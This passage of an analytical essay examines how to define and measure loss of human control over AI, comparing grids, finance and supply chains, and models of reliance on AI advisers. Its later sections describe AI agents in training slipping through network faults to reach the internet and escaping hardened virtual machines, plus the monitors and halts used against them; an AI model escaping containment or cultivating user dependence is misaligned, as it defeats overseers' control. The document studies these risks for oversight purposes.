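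Supply chains produce the strangest result, because nobody controls them as a whole even when they work well. People arguably can't regain control they never had, and on that reading both "yes" verdicts would become "no". But the same reading would exclude an AI system that nobody had ever controlled, however dangerous it was, which the definitions were probably not meant to do.

### How much "outside anyone's control" excludes

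On a strict definition of control, supply chains are outside anyone's control every day, so the definition can't distinguish a disaster from an ordinary day. The Safety Report's glossary uses a weaker definition, the ability to influence a system's behaviour "in a desired way", which counts almost everything as under control. Governments have that much control over supply chains, since they can ration steel or tax plastic bags. A hostile AI that had copied itself onto thousands of computers would also be under control if someone could slow it down by unplugging a few of them.

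The Singapore Consensus uses "control" in a third sense, to mean monitoring a system and intervening where necessary. An AI that nobody is monitoring would then be outside human control even if anyone could stop it immediately. Whichever meaning is right, a definition of loss of control has to rely mainly on the condition about recovery to separate dangerous cases from ordinary ones.

### Short failures and slow dependence

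That condition excludes short but deadly failures. Suppose an AI system that runs a dam opens the gates without permission, and the staff close them by hand an hour later. The staff regain control easily and by an obvious path, but the flood may have killed thousands of people.

The definition also works poorly for slow dependence. In the earlier example of a food distributor, an AI plans the deliveries while the human planners gradually leave. The AI does what the managers ask, so it never operates outside their control. If taking the work back would need two weeks of hiring and training in the first year, and six more weeks with each year that passes, it would need 32 weeks by the sixth year, far longer than the shops could last. Yet the path back is clear throughout, and no single year stands out as the one in which the company lost control.

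Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" for this reason, though they leave gradual human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. The Singapore Consensus includes gradual change, but under its definition the change would count as loss of control only when no clear path to regaining control remained. STAMP also fails to catch gradual loss of control, though it gives the most sensible answers in the table. The distributor could stay within every limit on stock and delivery times for years while losing the ability to manage without the AI.

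### Shutdown without its cost

The EU Code avoids the odd result for supply chains because "losing" an ability implies having had it. Its weakness is that the ability to shut a system down is only formal control. If a hospital's AI adjusts every patient's ventilator and no remaining staff could take over, the hospital can still switch the AI off, but patients would die. Being able to "reliably" shut down a system more naturally means that the switch works every time, though a lawyer might argue that people can't do it reliably if they would never dare to.

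A bill by the congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which Solender also describes, has the same gap. It would require AI companies to build in a human-activated "kill switch", but a company could comply in full and still sell a system that its customers depend on too much to turn off. A rule meant to ensure usable control would also have to require customers to show how long they could manage with the system off.

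### The case for the official definitions

One objection is that the substitution test removes the one word that matters, "AI". The official definitions were meant to single out AI that acts against its overseers. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues distinguish loss of control from ordinary malfunctions, and say it would require AI to hide its behaviour, carry out long-term plans and block people's attempts to stop it. Power grids don't deceive their operators, though markets come a little closer. British banks found ways round the limits on their deposits in the 1970s, but they wanted to lend more money and had no common plan to disable the regulator.

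Spanish engineers could restore their grid quickly partly because it did not resist them. People's success at recovering from blackouts and crashes is therefore a poor guide to how they would fare against an AI system that anticipates their next move. This is a good reason to treat AI separately from other systems.

A narrow definition is also better for emergency planning. Stix and colleagues worry that a loose one would lead to "crying wolf". Suppose a government sets up a team to respond to losses of control, and developers must report every case in which an AI breaks a rule. If the team receives 1,000 reports a year and only two are serious, it will probably stop treating them as urgent. If a narrower definition reduced that to 10 reports a year, the team could take each one seriously, even if eight turned out to be minor.

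These arguments support a narrow definition of the cause, but they do little to justify the condition about recovery. An emergency plan is useful only while people can still recover, so a team that waited until there was no clear way to regain control would start too late. In eight of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found, people could eventually contain the damage. The Senate bill's sixth item, subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms, is a better trigger for an emergency response because it can apply at the first attempt.

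Even that would miss some cases, because an agent with no overseer has no oversight to subvert. The Singapore Consensus warns that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents, some of which may soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace. Something similar happened in Australia after scientists released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles but spread across the north of the country. Nobody has found a way to remove them, so the case fits the description "no clear path to regaining control".

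The sixth item would also miss the food distributor, whose AI obeys every instruction. Regulators who rely on incident reports would not hear about it, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

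## Choosing a baseline and measuring a loss

The food distributor's managers could detect their slow loss of control by measuring how long the company would last without its AI and comparing that time with a baseline. The baseline could be what the company could do in the past, what it could do now without the AI, or a fixed minimum it should never fall below. A society has the same three options.

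Different baselines can give completely different results, all of them correct. Suppose that in 2020 a hospital could have run for ten days if its computers failed. It now uses AI to plan shifts and order drugs, and could run for only three. Similar hospitals that never bought the AI could run for four, because they have also given up paper records. The law requires two. The hospital has lost seven days compared with its own past and one day compared with the other hospitals, but it is still a day above the legal minimum.

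### What each baseline gets right and wrong

The best reason to use the past as a baseline is that it reveals slow decline. Managers who compare each year with the one before may never see a change worth worrying about, but comparing with the first year shows how much has been lost. There are also records of the past, so people don't have to guess what would have happened in a different world.

But this baseline counts the loss of abilities that people no longer need. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. They don't think this makes the person less empowered. That seems right for most travellers, but less so for a navy. The US Naval Academy began teaching navigation by the stars again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS.

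The measured loss also depends on the baseline year. No institution could limit a gas worldwide in 1930, so losing the ability to run the Montreal Protocol would not count as a loss against a 1930 baseline. Records can't show whether people had an ability they never tested, such as Spain's supposed control over rapid voltage changes.

Comparing the present with a world without the AI system has a different advantage because it separates the effect of AI from other causes. In the hospital example, six of the seven lost days had nothing to do with AI. Researchers made the same kind of comparison for the Montreal Protocol by simulating a world without it.

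However, one meaning of "without the AI system" is that the hospital never bought it. Hospitals that don't have the AI can help estimate what would have happened in that case. Once every hospital has bought it, the estimate has to come from a model.

It can also mean that the hospital switches the AI off tonight. This is easier to test but can give a perverse answer. Suppose the food distributor's planners used to deliver 90 percent of orders on time, the AI delivers 98 percent, and the few planners who remain would manage 20 percent without it. Compared with switching it off tonight, the AI raises on-time deliveries by 78 percentage points. That figure will grow as more planners leave, so the company's dependence would look like a benefit.

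A fixed minimum avoids this problem because it stays the same when skills fade. It also works for a system that nobody has ever controlled, a case that several official definitions of loss of control handle badly. For example, continental Europe's grid must be able to withstand the sudden loss of 3,000 MW. Similarly, British regulators have required since March 2025 that banks and insurers be able to keep disruption to each important service within a limit the firms set in advance.

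A minimum misses any loss that happens above it. A country that could once manage for 60 days without a service, and can now manage for three, still passes a two-day test. Minimums can also be unrealistic or go out of date. Few cities could last a week without electricity, so under a seven-day rule for every essential service, control would have counted as lost long before AI.

A fixed minimum is probably the best basis for a law, because companies can know in advance what they have to do. Regulators would still need past records to notice a decline before it reached the minimum, and comparisons with similar places to find out whether AI caused it.

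### What a person can still guarantee

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) proposes a way to measure loss in the simple case of one person and an AI that can only give advice. The person may come to depend on the advice even though they are free to ignore it. For example, someone who asks an AI for driving directions may stop checking them because they are usually right, and a year later may be unable to find the way alone.

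Oberman defines a person's power as what they can still guarantee, whatever the adviser says. The loss is the gap between what the person could have attained alone at the start and what they can attain now. Oberman sets four conditions for a good measure of power:

1. It doesn't depend on a guess about what people are likely to want. Some earlier measures average over many possible goals, so their results depend on how researchers weight the goals.
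2. It measures steering, not luck. Someone who receives good things whatever they do has no power over them, just as nobody controls the sunrise.
3. It has a meaningful zero and maximum. An adviser whose messages change nothing has no power, and one whose user always obeys has as much power as if it acted directly.
4. It allows subtraction, so that the loss comes out as a single number.

In symbols, the person's power is

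W(x, ε) = max(π) min(σ) V(x, ε, π, σ)

Here x is the person's situation, and ε is the share of their behaviour that follows the advice. π is their own plan for the rest of the time, σ is the adviser's choice of messages, and V is how much they get of what they want. The person picks the plan that works best against the most harmful messages the adviser could send. The loss at time t is

L(t) = A − E(B(t))

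where A is what the person could have attained alone at the start, B(t) is what they can attain from time t onwards given the advice they actually receive, and E means the average.

For example, suppose someone earns 1 point each day they do a task and nothing if they do something easier. Alone, they would do the task every day. If each day counts for 90 percent as much as the day before, their total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. Suppose instead that they follow an AI's advice on 40 percent of days. The worst adviser would always recommend the easier option, so they can guarantee only 0.6 points a day, or 6 in total.

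| What the AI recommends | Points guaranteed | Points attained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the easier option | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| The task, half the time | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Always the task | 6 | 10 | 0 |

The loss in the last row is zero because Oberman's formula gives credit for a helpful adviser. But the person can still guarantee only 6 points, since, as Oberman writes, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". The town supplied by a kind machine that nobody can change has the same problem. The fall in the guarantee, from 10 to 6, is therefore a better measure of lost control than the formula's loss, which also depends on how well things happen to be going.

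Following a hostile adviser only occasionally can still cause a large loss if mistakes are permanent. Oberman describes a world with one good state and one bad state that nobody can leave. With the same discounting, someone who starts in the good state and follows the adviser just 5 percent of the time loses about 3.1 of their 10 points.

### Reliance grows and skills fade

In Oberman's model, reliance changes with use:

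next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10 percent of the time after one message and 18.5 percent after two. The share eventually approaches two-thirds. An inspector who tested the person on the first day would have found nothing wrong. Oberman proves that no limit on the loss can come from a single check at the start that ignores how long the relationship will last. Inspectors therefore have to keep measuring control after a system goes into use.

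If, as in the model, people rate an adviser more highly when they rely on it, an AI trained to win approval may have a reason to build reliance. There is some evidence that people do this. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. In separate data on user feedback, people gave more positive ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion. The ratings don't show that the AI was trying to build reliance, and some users may like being told what to do.

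Oberman admits a weakness in the measure, which always compares people with their original unaided selves even though unaided skill decays with disuse. Suppose the person in the example gets out of practice and earns only 0.7 points on a day when they ignore the AI. They can now guarantee 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 points a day, or 4.2 in total, but the model's figure is still 6. The true fall in their guarantee is 10 − 4.2 = 5.8 points, not 4.

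Updating the baseline would make the problem worse. The person could now attain 7 points alone, so the gap would shrink to 7 − 4.2 = 2.8. If they lost the skill completely, both numbers and the gap would be zero. It is better to keep the original baseline and retest the person's unaided skill periodically.

Decay also limits what safeguards can do. Oberman shows that a limit on influence, imposed from outside the conversation, caps how much of the guarantee a person can lose. Regularly wiping the AI's memory can remove its incentive to build reliance. In one example, an AI seeking approval does best by never building reliance if sessions last 15 rounds, but by building it if they last 16. Neither safeguard restores a skill that the person has stopped practising.

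### From one person to a society

Oberman says that these results apply to a single relationship, not to society as a whole. One difficulty in extending them to society is that a limit on influence has to come from outside the relationship. A regulator can set that limit for one user, but regulators also use AI, so a whole society may have nobody outside to set it.

A society also has no single set of wants. Oberman can measure loss against what one person originally wanted, but a group may not have consistent preferences, like the voters in Condorcet's town. A measure of a society's loss therefore has to be based on particular goals, such as keeping food in the shops.

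The worst case is also harder to define for a society than for one person. For one person, it is the worst advice the AI could give. If the worst case for a society included everything that engineers, farmers and drivers might do, nobody could guarantee food or electricity even without AI. A useful test therefore has to assume that most people keep behaving roughly as they do now.

Finally, someone has to decide how to combine the power of different people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that gives most weight to people with little power. In their measure, someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of reaching any of them has power log₂ k. With their parameter for inequality set to 1, the combined power of two people with powers a and b is

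P = −log₂(2^(−a) + 2^(−b))

If two people can each choose among 4 goals, each has a power of 2, and P is 1. Suppose AI then lets one of them choose among 1,024 goals, a power of 10, but leaves the other with only 2 goals, a power of 1. Average power rises from 2 to 5.5, but P falls slightly, to 0.997. AI has greatly increased these people's power if we judge by the average, but under Heitzig and Potham's formula the gain to one doesn't quite make up for the loss to the other. The formula follows from their stated assumptions, including that some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Many people would accept that assumption, but it is a moral judgement that measurement can't settle.

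Data on individuals also may not show what happens to a society. Sharma and colleagues found that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential to distort beliefs about reality. Even if none did, a country could still have lost the ability to distribute food without AI.

### A profile with five lines

It is more practical to profile a society's control over each system separately, with one line for each of the five questions about targets, levers, halting, redirecting and who can do these things. The table gives these profiles for power grids, finance and supply chains.

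| Question | Power grids | Money and finance | Supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the society hold it to a target? | Yes for frequency. North American operators had to shed load 0.34 percent of the time in 2020–2024. | The Fed held its overnight rate in range throughout 2025, but inflation was 3.8 percent in October 2026 against a target of 2. | There is no overall target. |
| Can it move it by a lever? | Yes. New settings for power plants restore the frequency within minutes. | Partly. A rise of about 3 points in interest rates lowers inflation by 1.8 points after 27 months on one estimate, and by much less on others. | Partly. Rationing three metals helped to restrain American war production in 1943, though historians dispute how much it mattered. |
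| Can it halt it? | In sections. After the whole Spanish grid failed, restoring it took about 16 hours. | Yes, for a time. The New York exchange closed for more than four months in 1914, and American banks closed for a week in 1933. | One product at a time. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars within weeks in 1942. |
| Can it redirect it? | Yes. France went from a decision in 1974 to about three-quarters nuclear electricity by 1990. | Yes. Britain adopted an inflation target within weeks of leaving the exchange rate mechanism. | Slowly. Japan cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 to 60 percent in roughly a decade. |
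| Who can do this? | Operators and regulators, who have little authority over data centres | Central banks and ministers, though investors can make a policy too costly | Each firm in its own part, and a few states at chokepoints |

A low result on one line isn't always a problem, as supply chains show. The important questions are whether people can do what they are likely to need to do, and whether that is changing. Each entry should therefore have a date, so that people can compare it with a baseline later. It should also name the group that has the ability, because one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it, as Chin and colleagues point out.

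### Why one score would mislead

Combining the lines into a single score could mislead a government that tracks it from year to year, because a high mark on one line doesn't make up for a very low mark on another. Suppose one system scores 9, 9, 0 and 6 out of 10 for targets, levers, halting and redirecting, and another scores 6 on all four. Both total 24, but nobody can stop the first system if it starts to do harm. There is also no natural way to put a number on who has control.

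Gains and losses of control can also cancel out in a combined score. In 1992, Britain lost control of its exchange rate and began to gain control of inflation, so a score that weighted the two equally might not have changed.

The score could instead give extra weight to the lowest line, much as Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to the least powerful people. That would be better, but officials would still need to know which line was low before they could act.

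Combining measurements can mislead even within a single line. Suppose a country can halt a delivery service in an hour. It has three days' stock, and people can get 90 percent of what they need in other ways, so the country can live without the service for 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 days. Ten years later, an AI system runs the service. Engineers can halt it in a minute, but the country has only six hours' stock and no substitutes.

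| | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt the service | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| Time people can live without it | 30 days | 6 hours |
| Time left over if repairs take 3 days | 27 days | None (66 hours too short) |

Formal control has risen because the switch halts the system 60 times faster, but usable control has fallen sharply because people can live without the service for only 1/120 as long. A score that multiplied speed by endurance would fall by half. If engineers then cut the time to halt to 30 seconds, the score would return to its original level, although people could still last only six hours without the service.

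The country can last 29¾ fewer days than it could in the past, and it would fail a legal minimum of three days. If a similar country that kept its old delivery service can still last 20 days, the new system probably accounts for about 20 of the lost days and something else for the other 10.

### The AI halts of 2026

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI uses in its own research to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, every research job needs permission each time it asks a model for output, so once someone has marked a job as stopped, the system refuses its next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because earlier permissions are stored temporarily. If Control Room itself breaks down, all requests from the jobs it covers are refused.

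However, the 35 seconds cover only the last step of the control loop. On 20 September, an AI agent in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the timings from OpenAI's account. Automatic monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours, and 35 seconds is less than half a percent of that time.

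Detection was faster than OpenAI's rules required. Under a procedure the company had introduced in August, monitors raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and staff must pause the job if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The decision to stop seems to have taken much longer than the procedure allowed. Making that decision sooner would have helped, whereas a faster off switch would have made almost no difference.

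OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. A pause of some training earlier in the year had lasted two weeks. Both pauses affected models in development, so they show that a company can briefly halt its own research, but not how long its customers could manage without its products. The 35-second limit doesn't cover public services either. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking those offline, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the safeguards it now uses at each stage from training to public release.

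A government has also halted models that were already in use. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. This is better evidence of public control than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic didn't choose to withdraw the models. But the order covered only two models, and customers could presumably use others in the meantime.

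| Question | Evidence from 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Can people hold AI to a target? | OpenAI tries to keep models in training off the internet, but agents got through in July and September. | A success rate over a stated period |
| Can they move it by a lever? | Nothing comparable to the estimates for interest rates | How far any one rule or setting changes what AI does across society |
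| Can they halt it? | 35 seconds for OpenAI's research jobs, an 11-day pause in training, and a 19-day withdrawal of two public models | How long essential services could manage without AI |
| Can they redirect it? | OpenAI moved its frontier training offline within four months of the July breach. | Any record over years, or for the industry as a whole |
| Who can do this? | Company managers and the US government | Whether majorities, or people in other countries, could do any of it |

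The line on targets has some data, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program). OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training. These tests found weaknesses that people could fix, but they don't show how often the improved containment will hold.

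Keeping control also takes resources, including computing power for monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that for every 100 units of computing OpenAI uses for its work, it would need about 20 more for monitoring. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do about 20 percent more work with the same chips. Companies may therefore be tempted to give up some control even when they know how to keep it.

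There is almost no data for the lines on levers and redirecting. For the line on halting, the most important missing data is on how long organizations can cope without the system. Governments could start collecting this data by having each bank, hospital and food distributor switch off its AI for a trial period every year and report how well it coped.
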